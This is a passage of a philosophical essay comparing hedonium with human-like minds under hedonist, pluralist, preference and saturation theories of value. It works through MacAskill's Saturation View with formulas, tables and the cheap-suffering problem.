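People's choices also give us some evidence about *n*. A commenter on Crisp's post couldn't think of any knowledge valuable enough to outweigh a severe migraine. If most of us would give up a piece of knowledge to avoid a severe migraine, knowledge probably isn't worth thousands of times as much as feeling well. But hardly anyone would give up everybody they love to be free of migraines.

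### Lopsided lives

The table assumes that pleasure and the other goods simply add up. Many people who find hedonium empty would deny this, because they think no amount of pleasure could make up for a life with nothing else in it.

Pummer raises a problem for views like this. He targets pluralism about wellbeing, the view that at least two kinds of thing are good for us in themselves. His examples are the reverse of hedonium, lives with no pleasure and a lot of pain but plenty of knowledge, friendship and so on. It seems plausible that if such a life contains enough pain, there is a limit to how good it can be, however much knowledge we add.

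Suppose a pluralist accepts this limit only for lives with at least a certain amount of pain. Two lives could then be identical except that one has just reached that amount and the other has very slightly less. If we add the same enormous quantity of knowledge and friendship to both, the second life can become as good as we like, while the first stays below the limit. A tiny difference in pain has then made an arbitrarily large difference to how good the life is. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it very hard to believe.

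The pluralist could instead limit how much the other goods can add to *any* life. In Pummer's illustration, the limit is 1,000 units of wellbeing. Raising a life's non-hedonic goods from 5 units to 200 improves it by 699, but raising them from 500 to 20 million improves it by less than a hundredth of a unit. He thinks it implausible that such gains should matter so much in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Hedonism avoids both problems. Pummer counts this in its favour but doesn't claim that it makes hedonism the best theory overall.

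He leaves open whether similar problems arise for lives that lack other goods, and I think they do. Suppose that no amount of pleasure can raise a life without friendship above some limit, but that a trace of friendship removes the limit. Two blissful minds could then differ enormously in value because one had a trace of friendship. A designer would add the trace, and the best design would be hedonium with the smallest amount of friendship that counts, which is not what critics of hedonium had in mind.

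Suppose instead that pleasure can add only so much to any one life. This limit barely affects the value of hedonium, because a designer can make more lives. If a human-like life is worth 1,000 units and a friendless one at most 10, hedonium is still worth more when the energy for one human-like life can support more than a hundred blissful ones near the limit. A designer might also end each blissful life as it approached the limit and start another in its place. Pummer mentions that such limits lead to a further problem about how we divide experience into lives, though he doesn't explain it there, and hedonium looks like a good example of that problem.

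A pluralist can avoid valuing hedonium by denying that pleasure is good on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which pleasure is good only when it meets a further condition, such as being pleasure in something that exists or that deserves it. If hedonium failed the condition, it would have no value. But it is hard to find a condition that hedonium fails and a baby's pleasure in a warm bath meets. Requiring knowledge or achievement would probably exclude the baby's pleasure too, and requiring only that something real causes the pleasure would include hedonium whose pleasure was caused by a heater.

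### Cheap desires

On preference theories, the best design might be a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, an example from Shulman and Bostrom. A designer could fill a galaxy with such minds, and they would all already be satisfied.

These minds needn't last long. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a satisfied preference needs a lasting individual to have it. A mind sophisticated enough to have preferences might also want to go on existing, or not to be reset, in which case it might be wrong to switch it off as soon as it was satisfied. But a designer could leave those preferences out. Human-like minds do worse because they want scarce and incompatible things. For example, if ten people want to win the same race, at least nine will be disappointed.

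Many people find the star-wishers even emptier than hedonium. One reason is that we usually want something because we think it is good, and getting it matters because of what we get. When someone installs a desire merely to satisfy it, getting the object matters only because it is wanted. Derek Parfit illustrated this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always at hand. If we add up satisfied desires, your life gets better with every dose, but hardly anybody would accept the drug.

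Philosophers have proposed several restrictions on which preferences count:

- **Informed preferences.** John Harsanyi and others count only what someone would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. This removes desires that rest on mistakes, but the wish about the stars doesn't rest on one. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who most enjoys counting blades of grass, and more information needn't change his mind.
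- **Preferences about one's own life.** Parfit considers a stranger on a train whose recovery from an illness you hope for and never hear about. It seems odd that this recovery should make *your* life better. Excluding such preferences rules out the stars, but a designer could switch to minds that each want their own memory to contain the number fourteen.
- **Global preferences.** Parfit also suggests counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about large parts of it. You would prefer a life without the drug, so taking it makes you worse off. This is the most demanding of the three for a designer, since the mind has to understand its life and be able to compare it with others. But a designer could make a mind that understood its life and preferred it exactly as it was.

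We could also exclude preferences that someone installed on purpose. But humans didn't choose their basic desires either, and the preference theorist would have to explain why it is better to get them from evolution than from a designer. All these restrictions increase the resources needed for even the most efficient satisfied mind, which narrows its lead over human-like minds, but minds very unlike ours could still meet them.

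A more radical response is that creating a desire and satisfying it does no good, while creating one and frustrating it does harm. The star-wishers would then have the same value as an empty galaxy, and ordinary people, who always have some frustrated desires, would have less.

Hedonists can say more simply that the star-wishers seem empty because they feel nothing. If they also felt intense joy that the stars exist, far fewer people would think they were worthless.

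### Losing one part of what matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, thinks that value has many parts and that we could ruin the future by leaving out just one of them. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that seeks the feelings humans most enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, and it has done none of these things. In the opposite case, a machine makes real discoveries but there is nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that the second case is possible, but he regards both futures as almost worthless. (He makes the same claim about a future without boredom, which raises the separate question of whether repetition adds value.)

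Hedonium resembles his first case. He wants the future to preserve what humans care about, but he isn't arguing for human-like minds, because beings quite unlike us could preserve it too. He says he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand.

Even if value has many parts, losing one does not necessarily destroy all of it. If ten equally important parts add up, a future without one of them keeps 90 per cent of the value. The loss is total only if the parts multiply, or combine in some other way that makes each of them essential.

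Even then, human-like minds needn't be close to the best. Take a mind of fixed size that uses a fraction *x* of its computation for pleasure and *y* for all other goods. Suppose the amount of each is proportional to the computation used for it, and the mind's value is their product, *xy*. Hedonium scores zero, because *y* is zero. The best design uses half for each and scores 0.25. A human-like mind that used 1 per cent for pleasure, 20 per cent for the other goods and the rest for things like balance and digestion would score 0.002, which is 0.8 per cent of the best. These fractions are invented, but they show that someone can agree with Yudkowsky about hedonium and still think that human-like minds produce only a tiny fraction of the value that the same computation could.

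The LessWrong entry *Complexity of value* describes someone trying to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" means. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a simulated world. The teacher then starts to explain why it matters that beliefs are true. A hedonist would reject the first suggestion if the algorithms felt nothing, but would have no objection in principle to the second, apart from the energy a whole brain uses. A hedonist would think the teacher's corrections after that make the future worse.

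Yudkowsky describes our dislike of repetition as an algorithm that evolution happened to give us, so hedonists may also ask why such an accident should decide how a galaxy is used. He would answer that there is no standard outside human minds to judge by, and that even the wish to welcome alien values is a human one. By the same reasoning, the hedonist's preference for pleasure alone is just another product of human brains. Hedonists can deny this only if they have some special access to the goodness of pleasure, as Rawlette claims, but Carlsmith's objection to that claim seems strong.

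### Pleasure or happy lives

The forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, addressed to utilitarians who believe that only pleasure and pain matter, argues that they tend to picture the best future as an enormous number of happy lives, but that their theory doesn't support this picture. At present only living things feel pleasure, so getting more of it means improving lives. A more advanced civilisation could simulate a man in the moment when his girlfriend agrees to marry him and run that moment in a loop, which would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship. If a butterfly sipping nectar turned out to produce more pleasure for the same amount of computation, the civilisation would simulate the butterfly instead.

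Even if whole lives were the best way to produce pleasure, those lives might be solitary. The essay draws a comparison with the online game World of Warcraft, which slows down when many players gather in one place because the server has to send each of them updates on all the others. A thousand simulated people who all know one another need 999,000 mental models of each other between them, while a thousand people living alone need only think about things like trees and rocks. I doubt that company would add much computation for human-like minds, because nobody has to know everyone, and estimates of the computation a brain needs already include whatever it uses to think about other people. A hedonist could still save energy by leaving out the ability to think about others.

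Hedonists might reply that if consciousness requires beliefs, plans and a sense of oneself over time, the most efficient way to produce pleasure will involve something like a life. The essay answers with an analogy. Suppose someone says that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that we shouldn't maximise it if it stopped rising with people's welfare. That person really cares about welfare, even if the two are closely correlated in practice. Likewise, anyone who would stop maximising pleasure if it no longer came with happy lives doesn't think that pleasure is what fundamentally matters.

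The analogy works against people who would stop, but a committed hedonist would carry on and say it's just too bad if humans aren't the right containers for pleasure. The essay calls this view "pretty absurd", which is more an intuition than an argument. The butterfly also makes that intuition stronger than it should be, because we tend to assume a butterfly's pleasure is faint. It is harder to dismiss a universe in which every moment is as good as the happiest moment of somebody's life.

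A compromise is to count pleasure only when it occurs in something like a human life. According to the essay, this would remove the worry but may exclude the pleasures of some animals. Defenders of the compromise would also have to explain why pleasure counts only in such a life, and their reason might turn out to be another good that hedonism leaves out.

Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, offers a way to put individuals first without giving up utilitarianism. Critics complain that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness. Chappell recommends that utilitarians adopt "welfarism", the view that individuals are what matter and that happiness matters because it is good for them. He contrasts this with "utility fundamentalism", which holds that people matter because happiness, the thing of value, occurs in them.

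He also rejects the charge that utilitarians must treat people's interests as interchangeable means to a total. On what he calls token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate thing worth caring about. If we can help only one of two people, the gain to one may outweigh the loss to the other, but it doesn't replace what the other has lost the way one banknote replaces another.

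A welfarist values pleasure because it is good for individuals, so filling space with pleasure for its own sake makes no sense to them. A hedonist can also be a welfarist. If each hedonium mind is an individual, its bliss is good for that mind, and a hedonist can want the mind to exist for its own sake. Chappell's distinction then changes the reason for valuing hedonium, but not how much of it there is to value. If hedonium contained no individuals, a welfarist would see no value in it.

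Why someone cares about happiness may matter more for the decision to create anyone at all than for the choice between the two designs. Someone who cares about happiness because they care about individuals has an obvious reason to make existing people happier, but it is less obvious that they have a reason to create new individuals so that there will be more happiness. Human-like minds in distant galaxies don't exist yet either, so this doubt is no reason to prefer them to hedonium.

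## Whether repeating the same experience adds value

On a hedonist view, a designer who had found the process that yields the most pleasure per joule would have no reason to build anything else. A galaxy of hedonium might therefore hold a single moment of bliss, repeated an enormous number of times. Yudkowsky objects to a future of this kind, in which a mind without boredom replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Someone who raises this objection can accept that the moment is wonderful and that every copy feels it, but still deny that the trillionth copy adds as much value as the first.

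### The monoculture problem

*The Saturation View* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill drafted for the research group Forethought as part of joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives. Almost all of these lives are different from one another, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and he knows of no existing formal theory of population ethics that captures this.

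Two principles shared by almost all prominent theories together imply that Homogeneity is best. According to Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if someone is better off in it and everyone else is at least as well off. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, whoever those people are.

Suppose that Variety contains a sailor whose life is worth 98, a composer at 99 and a gardener at 100. Raising the sailor and the composer to 100, while they remain a sailor and a composer, makes the world better by Pareto. By Anonymity, the improved world is as good as one with three copies of the gardener, each at 100, because both have three people at 100. Three copies of the gardener are therefore better than the original trio.

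Theories based on averages or equality also rank Homogeneity higher, because it has the higher average and is perfectly equal. The same problem arises for any theory on which only levels of wellbeing matter. If a civilisation can search for the most efficient life and copy it exactly, such a theory implies that it should spend all its resources on copies of that life, or of a few lives that tie for first place. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

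Hedonium is the hedonist's monoculture, but a universe of copies of one very happy human would be a monoculture too. The monoculture problem is therefore a reason to prefer human-like minds only if they differ from one another. It may also matter how much each copy contains. One reader of MacAskill's replies to comments, also titled *The Saturation View*, pointed out that if friendship is part of wellbeing, and nobody can be as good a friend to their own clone, then a designer would have to copy at least something like a community, not just one person. The reader didn't find a universe of copied and improved Earths obviously worse than a more varied one.

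We also learn little from the comparison about how much variety is worth. Lives in Variety are nearly as good as those in Homogeneity, so someone who prefers Variety gives up very little, but a civilisation that chose people over hedonium might be giving up a factor of a thousand in value.

### Is variety good in itself?

We can explain the preference for Variety without supposing that variety has any value of its own. Varied societies explore and learn more, which tends to make their members better off. We may carry this lesson over to Homogeneity, where it doesn't apply because everyone is very well off by definition. We are also unsure what is valuable, and a varied future is a hedge against having picked the wrong thing. Someone could want variety for that reason while believing that the true theory, whichever it is, would favour a monoculture.

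The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* develops the first explanation further, drawing on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people can't work out which lives are good by reasoning alone and have to find out through "experiments in living". On this account, people need variety to discover what is worth wanting. That would be a strong reason not to turn galaxies into hedonium early on, but a weaker one for a civilisation that had been experimenting for a billion years, unless such experiments never end.

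MacAskill accepts that variety has these benefits but doesn't think they fully explain the intuition. The Forethought draft describes a hypothetical moment, perhaps of falling in love or of creative insight, far more wonderful than anything humans have experienced. It never happens, because another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the world contains near-endless repetitions of that one instead. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. A reader of *The Saturation View* on LessWrong replied that this feeling could come from the usefulness of new experiences, and that someone with no memory of either moment would pick the better one, however often they had already had it.

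MacAskill also appeals to what we would want within a single life. If we were offered an extraordinarily long life, most of us would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over repeating the single best one, even if we were guaranteed never to be bored. Some utilitarians assess a world by imagining that one person lives through every life in it. If that person would want variety, then perhaps the world should contain a variety of experiences.

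The LessWrong reader's point about memory also applies here. When we imagine the long life, we probably picture someone who can look back and see that it was all the same. An observer who lived through a billion hedonium minds in turn would remember none of them, so each would feel as fresh as the first. Another LessWrong reader objected that we judge a life as a whole because we want it to amount to something, and that we needn't judge a universe that way. MacAskill answers that utilitarians don't regard the boundaries between persons as fundamental. But a utilitarian could agree and conclude that the boundaries between *moments* aren't fundamental either, in which case the best life might be the best moment repeated.

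Another argument draws on things that seem valuable simply because they exist. Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than any replica of it, and each further replica seems to matter less. Reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. One reader of *The Saturation View* on the Effective Altruism Forum didn't share the intuition. The reader didn't care whether a polar bear walked a route that no bear had walked before, if it made no difference to anyone's welfare. Minds also differ from statues. Losing one replica of the *David* matters little partly because people can see another, but nobody else can have a particular hedonium mind's bliss, so if that mind never exists, one fewer being feels bliss.

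The remaining argument is that a theory valuing variety can solve other problems, including Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The same reader observed that this supports the whole theory more directly than it supports variety. That seems fair, though a theory's success elsewhere can be some reason to believe its starting assumption, depending on whether the theory creates worse problems.

### The Saturation View

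MacAskill's theory first sorts experiences into types. An experience's type includes its emotional quality (joy, awe, cosiness), its complexity, whether it is visual or auditory, and what it is about. The type does not include how good the experience feels, so a mildly pleasant bike ride and a very pleasant one can belong to the same type. The theory assigns a distance to each pair of types, which is small when the types are similar, and a size to each region of types. The result is a landscape of possible experiences, which MacAskill compares to a colour wheel in a dark room under an array of tiny lamps.

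Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its own type and, more weakly, to nearby lamps. The draft calls the total current at a place its "intensity", which here means the amount of welfare around that place rather than the strength of any one feeling. For experiences of type *t<sub>i</sub>* with positive welfare *u<sub>i</sub>*, the intensity at a place *s* is

$$I^{+}(s)=\sum_{i} u_i\,\kappa\!\left(\frac{d(t_i,s)}{r(u_i)}\right)$$

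where *d* is distance and *r* is how far the experience reaches. The function *κ* equals 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach.

A function *φ* then turns intensity into brightness. It rises quickly at first and flattens out towards an upper limit of 1. The draft's simplest example is

$$\varphi(x)=\frac{x}{x+1}$$

With this function, the first unit of intensity adds 0.5 to the brightness, the second adds about 0.17, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. The value of a world is the brightness of the whole landscape, with bad experiences treated in the same way and subtracted:

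$$V=\int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^{+}(s)\big)\,d\mu(s)-\int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^{-}(s)\big)\,d\mu(s)$$

Here *C*(*s*) is the most value available at each place *s*, and *μ* measures the size of regions. The total available value is finite, so the view is bounded.

Where the light is still dim, the curve is nearly straight and the theory behaves like the total view. MacAskill would like this to hold for all ordinary populations. He suggests other curves, such as

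$$\varphi(x)=\frac{x}{(1+x^{m})^{1/m}}$$

With *m* = 10, this stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line up to halfway to the limit.

The theory keeps versions of Pareto and Anonymity that hold types fixed. Making the sailor and the composer happier is still an improvement if they remain a sailor and a composer. But replacing them with gardeners is no longer neutral, because some types of life would then go unlived.

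On the Saturation View, a second copy of an experience is worth almost as much as the first. MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that exact copies are one experience. A designer could get around that idea by making a trivial change to each copy. On the Saturation View, such a change adds no value, because the altered copy is still right beside the original in the landscape of experiences.

To avoid the repugnant conclusion, the theory needs a further assumption, which the Forethought draft calls low-welfare confinement. It holds that barely good experiences, however many there are, can cover only a range of types worth less in total than what better experiences can achieve. MacAskill argues that some types, such as creative insight, don't come in a barely good form. A reader of *The Saturation View* called the assumption ad hoc, since faint pleasures might be just as varied as strong ones.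 The assumption could matter a good deal for hedonium, because if the most efficient design is a huge number of very mild pleasures, its total value is limited however many galaxies it fills.

A commenter on *The Saturation View* argued that the limits on value might never be reached, because there are arbitrarily many complicated computations and each could be a unique experience. Every experience would then count in full, and the repugnant conclusion would return for lives that mix joy and misery in almost equal amounts. But to count in full, experiences have to be very different from each other, not just unique, and the theory stipulates that the total value available across all types is finite. MacAskill accepts that a world of such mixed lives could be better than a smaller, happier one, and says he doesn't find this repugnant.

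### A landscape with nine types

The Forethought draft illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid of experience types. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or bad, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and their welfare stays in that cell. An experience of any other type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A type in a corner therefore reaches four cells, and a type in the middle of an edge reaches six.

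Suppose there are two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6, and a turquoise one with welfare −4. The draft gives this world a value of 2, which fits a layout with red and turquoise in corners and purple on the edge next to red. Red's 8 units put 2 in each of four cells. Purple's 6 units put 1 in each of six cells, which include all four of red's, so four cells have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1. Turquoise puts a negative intensity of 1 in each of four cells. Since *φ*(3) = 0.75 and *φ*(1) = 0.5, the value is

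$$4(0.75)+2(0.5)-4(0.5)=2$$

On the total view, it would be 3 + 5 + 6 − 4 = 10.

No quantity of a single type can take the value above 6, because one type reaches at most six cells and each cell is worth at most 1. All the types together can approach 9. The same welfare is also worth more when it is spread across types. Twelve units of one edge type give an intensity of 2 in six cells, for a value of 4. If six of those units go to the type on the opposite edge instead, the value is 5. With only 0.12 units in total, either arrangement is worth about 0.118, close to its value on the total view.

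Two types on opposite edges together reach all nine cells, so a pair of monocultures could come arbitrarily close to the maximum in this small landscape. MacAskill doesn't intend this result to hold in the full theory. He thinks that each experience should reach only a tiny part of the landscape, and that a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells.

### Hedonium against a thousand kinds of mind

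The draft doesn't compare hedonium with human-like minds in numbers, but an invented example can. Suppose hedonium is a single type and human-like minds span 1,000 types, all too far apart to light one another's regions. Each type can contribute at most 1. A unit of resources produces 1,000 units of welfare as hedonium and 1 unit as human-like minds. If a civilisation has resources *R*, and the human-like population divides them equally among its types, the two futures are worth

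$$V_{\text{hedonium}}=\frac{1000R}{1+1000R}\qquad V_{\text{human-like}}=\frac{R}{1+R/1000}$$

The table adds a third future, which divides the same resources among a million types, each as efficient as human-like minds.

| Resources *R* | Hedonium | Human-like minds | A million types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 999 | 500,000 |
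| Upper limit | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When resources are scarce, hedonium is 500 times as good as human-like minds, because neither is close to its limit and the more efficient option is therefore better. The two are equally good at *R* = 1. At *R* = 1,000, human-like minds are 500 times as good as hedonium, even though hedonium produces 1,000 times as much pleasure per unit of resources.

Human-like minds then run into the same problem. If a million types are possible, human-like minds can never achieve more than 0.1 per cent of the maximum. Unlike on a linear view, their share of achievable value depends on the size of the universe. With *R* = 1,000, they achieve about half of what the full range of types would, and with *R* = 1,000,000 only 0.2 per cent. MacAskill also concludes, without giving numbers, that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still capture only a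 small fraction of possible value if all those lives were human-inspired and none were alien or artificial in form.

The example is unfair to hedonium in one respect. Bliss might come in many types, such as warmth, relief, triumph or awe, and some of these might need very little machinery. If hedonium has *n* types, human-like minds overtake it at

$$R=\frac{999n}{1000-n}$$

With 100 types of hedonium, this happens at *R* = 111, and with 500 types, at *R* = 999. If there are as many types of hedonium as of human-like mind, it never happens. On this view, varied hedonium is then the better choice, because it has the same range as human-like minds and is a thousand times as efficient.

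It is hard to say where a real civilisation would fall on this scale. MacAskill suggests, as an example, that it might take 10³⁶ copies to get more than halfway to one type's limit. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at a time, so a civilisation of one type there would easily pass that point. But bringing 10²⁴ types halfway would take 10⁶⁰ lives. At 10³⁸ lives a century, that is 10²⁴ years, far longer than any star will shine. A civilisation could bring only a small fraction of that many types halfway, and would do best to begin with those that need the fewest resources. On these figures, the Saturation View rules out endless copies of one moment, but efficiency still matters a great deal.

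The result then depends on how much of the landscape simple bliss occupies, and no independent fact settles that. MacAskill acknowledges that he treats the distances and sizes, for now, as mathematical devices that generate the verdicts he wants, and he leaves open whether a prior idea of similarity could ground them. The Cosmos Institute objects that a theorist who fits the landscape to his own intuitions will get those intuitions back as results. This is a serious difficulty here, because someone who finds hedonium empty can give it one small region, and the theory will then rank it low without giving anyone else a reason to agree.

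### Variety that nobody feels

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's life better. The forum essay *The Reified Referent* (2026) develops this objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world, yet on the Saturation View the first world is better. According to the essay, this makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who watches both rooms and enjoys the contrast. Since no such spectator exists, we would be making real people worse off because of "the boredom of a ghost".

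If variety made people feel better, as novelty and surprise often do, their wellbeing would already include that benefit. Several readers suspected that people who favour Variety count it twice, first as part of the wellbeing in each life and again as a feature of the overall pattern.

MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in a world, not about variety benefiting anyone. He adds that a strict ban on such claims would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. He also returns to choices within a life. Someone who chooses varied experiences over endless repetition of the best one leaves some of their future moments worse than they could have been, but he thinks this is no objection, because the life as a whole is richer. *The Reified Referent* would reject the first reply, since it denies that even truth has value apart from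 experience.

A harder question for critics is whether adding up welfare also needs a spectator, since nobody feels the total. *The Reified Referent* raises this objection to its own argument and acknowledges that it is puzzling. It answers that someone who adds up welfare only counts votes that real beings have cast, whereas someone who discounts repetition casts a vote of their own. One reader replied that adding is also a choice, since we could instead average the votes or give priority to the worst off, and the votes don't determine which method we should use.

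The objection that nobody benefits from variety is also weaker when we are deciding whom to create. In the sealed rooms, the same two people exist either way. If a civilisation makes hedonium instead of people, different beings exist, and none of them is better off than they would otherwise have been. Anyone who thinks one way of filling a lifeless galaxy is better than another is already making a comparison that nobody in either world experiences. They can still hold that only the welfare of those who come to exist should count, but they need a further reason for it.

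Another reader reversed the objection, arguing that because two identical experiences are indistinguishable from the inside, it is unclear who benefits when somebody adds a copy. If exact copies add little, near-copies should add only slightly more, because it would be strange if changing one pixel doubled the value of a world. This argument leads to something like the Saturation View without assuming that variety is good, but it does assume that copies are not fully separate subjects.

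### Lives in distant places

Unlike the total view, the Saturation View doesn't let us compare two populations without knowing who else exists, because an experience may add less value if there are similar ones elsewhere. If enough people in other galaxies have had lives like yours, a long and happy life for you adds almost nothing to the value of the universe. A reader of *The Saturation View* found this very hard to accept, and added that we could probably never find out whether such people exist.

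In the invented example, hedonium was 500 times as good as human-like minds when the civilisation had 0.001 units of resources. If aliens beyond our reach had already spent 1 unit on hedonium, our hedonium would add only 0.000001, while human-like minds would still add 0.001, making them a thousand times as good. The best use of our galaxy would have changed because of something we couldn't observe. It seems possible that many hedonist civilisations would settle on the same efficient design. If so, the Saturation View gives us a reason to make something that only we would think of.

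The Forethought draft replies that any theory that values variety must have this feature, because whether something is varied depends on what else there is. It also argues that the effect is limited, because the values of populations whose experiences fall in different regions simply add up, and if each experience reaches only a tiny region, small populations will hardly ever overlap. A familiar objection to theories of this kind is that they make the lives of the ancient Egyptians affect whether we should have children. MacAskill answers that if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem quite natural to prefer making something new. The forum reader granted that the effect is small in ordinary cases, but argued that the repugnant conclusion also involves enormous populations, so someone who uses it against the total view can't dismiss enormous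 numbers when they count against his own view.

An infinite universe would be a more extreme case. If it is varied enough, it already contains every possible type of experience infinitely many times. MacAskill concedes that on the simplest version of his theory, each type would then already contribute all the value it can, so nothing anyone did could make such a world better. He leans towards a version that measures intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal quantities, so that one more happy life always adds an infinitesimal amount of value. The total view has trouble with infinite worlds too, since adding a finite amount of happiness to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged.

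### Cheap suffering

The theory's greatest difficulty is with suffering. If brightness has a limit for bad experiences as well as good ones, more suffering of a familiar kind hardly makes a world worse. Suppose one type of suffering has an intensity of 1,000. With *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), adding another 1,000 units makes the world worse by only 0.0005. A pleasure of 0.001 in an unlit region would outweigh this, although the added suffering is a million times as large. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers difficulties of this kind the strongest argument against his view.

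The problem matters for any future that might contain dolorium. In the invented example, suppose a civilisation with *R* = 1,000 spends half its resources on human-like minds and half on dolorium, which is a single type and as efficient at producing pain as hedonium is at producing pleasure. The human-like minds are worth about 333 and the dolorium subtracts at most 1, so the future counts as very good. On the total view, its value is 500 minus 500,000. Most people would surely side with the total view here, since each being in agony suffers no less because there are many others.

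We could let suffering add up without limit and apply saturation only to good experiences. Dolorium would then count in full. But the worst futures could be far worse than the best are good, and MacAskill objects that we would have to accept guaranteed terrible outcomes to avoid tiny chances of even worse ones. He also thinks that variety may make suffering worse. He imagines a Diverse Hell, where everyone is tortured differently, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He weakly favours the view that Diverse Hell is worse, even though it contains slightly less total suffering.

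Some readers didn't share this intuition. MacAskill replied that the theory could treat all bad experiences as one type, so that variety among tortures made no difference. This would solve the problem of the two hells, but additional suffering would still matter little, because every torture would count towards the same limit.

MacAskill's main defence is that other theories face the same problem once they put a lower limit on how bad a world can be. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or take an option that creates one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the existing suffering has brought the world close enough to the limit, the trillion lives make it only minutely worse, and anyone who maximises expected value should take the option.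 He concludes that we have to accept that vast extra suffering can barely make the world worse, accept extreme gambles, or give up maximising expected value. He would make the problem rarer by setting the limit astronomically far down, so that it arose only after an astronomical number of near-copies. But dolorium would consist of an astronomical number of near-copies, so it would still raise the problem.

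## When a human-like future counts as nearly the best possible

If value has an upper limit, a universe of people might come close to it, even though hedonium would do so with less energy. The limit needn't depend on variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask more generally how the value of a future grows with the resources a civilisation uses, and common-sense utopia is their main test case.

In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can join whichever communities suit them. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural world, and hardly any animal or digital being suffers. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might think there was little left to improve. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude "easygoing liberalism". It implies that common-sense utopia is at least mostly great and perhaps "near-best",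 which they define as 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future.

They distrust the feeling that such a future is nearly ideal. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and notice what else is missing. We may make the same mistake about whole societies. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived among grave wrongs, such as slavery, that often weren't obvious even to the victims. These are good reasons to suspect that common-sense utopia has flaws we can't see, but we can't infer from them whether those flaws would remove 5 per cent of the achievable value or nearly all of it.

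### Too few minds or the wrong kind

Common-sense utopia could fall short because it is small, or because human-like minds use energy poorly. We can compare these losses by taking a linear view and supposing that hedonium is 1,000 times as good per joule as human-like minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 10²² reachable stars in 20 billion galaxies, and Bostrom estimated that one star could run 10²⁵ human-like minds.

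| Future | Share of achievable value |
|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 10⁻³⁹ |
| Human-like minds using all the energy of one star | 10⁻²⁵ |
| Hedonium using all the energy of one star | 10⁻²² |
| Hedonium throughout one galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Human-like minds throughout all the galaxies | 0.001 |
| Hedonium throughout all the galaxies | 1 |

Staying small reduces the value of common-sense utopia by a factor of 10³⁶, and having human-like minds reduces it by a factor of 1,000. These factors multiply, so neither spreading nor changing the kind of mind achieves much without the other, even though the first factor is far larger. Spreading people to every star raises the share of the best possible value from practically nothing to 0.1 per cent, and replacing them with hedonium then adds the other 99.9 per cent. If the civilisation made the changes in the opposite order, nearly all the gain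 would seem to come from spreading.

### Linear views

On a linear view, a universe of people has 1/*k* of the best possible value, so it is mostly great only if *k* is at most 2, and near-best only if *k* is at most about 1.1. If value per joule has a fat tail, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, *k* is probably higher than that.

Some linear views can favour human-like lives over hedonium, though. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse even if it is happy. Suppose the level is 10 units, and the same energy can support one human-like life worth 1,000 units or a million brief hedonium lives worth 1 unit each. The human-like life adds 990 units. Each hedonium life falls 9 units short, so together they subtract 9 million.

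A designer could avoid this by making each hedonium life longer. One hedonium life worth a million units would add 999,990, about a thousand times as much as the human-like life. Human-like minds remain the better choice only if hedonium can't have long lives, perhaps because a mind without memory counts as a new individual at every moment.

Even a classical utilitarian might find each additional galaxy less useful than the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that she might aim for some chance of creating infinite value, or try to bargain with any beings who are simulating our universe. She would try the most promising methods first. This wouldn't bring a future of human-like minds much closer to the best possible, because a near-best future would still have to be optimised for something very unusual.

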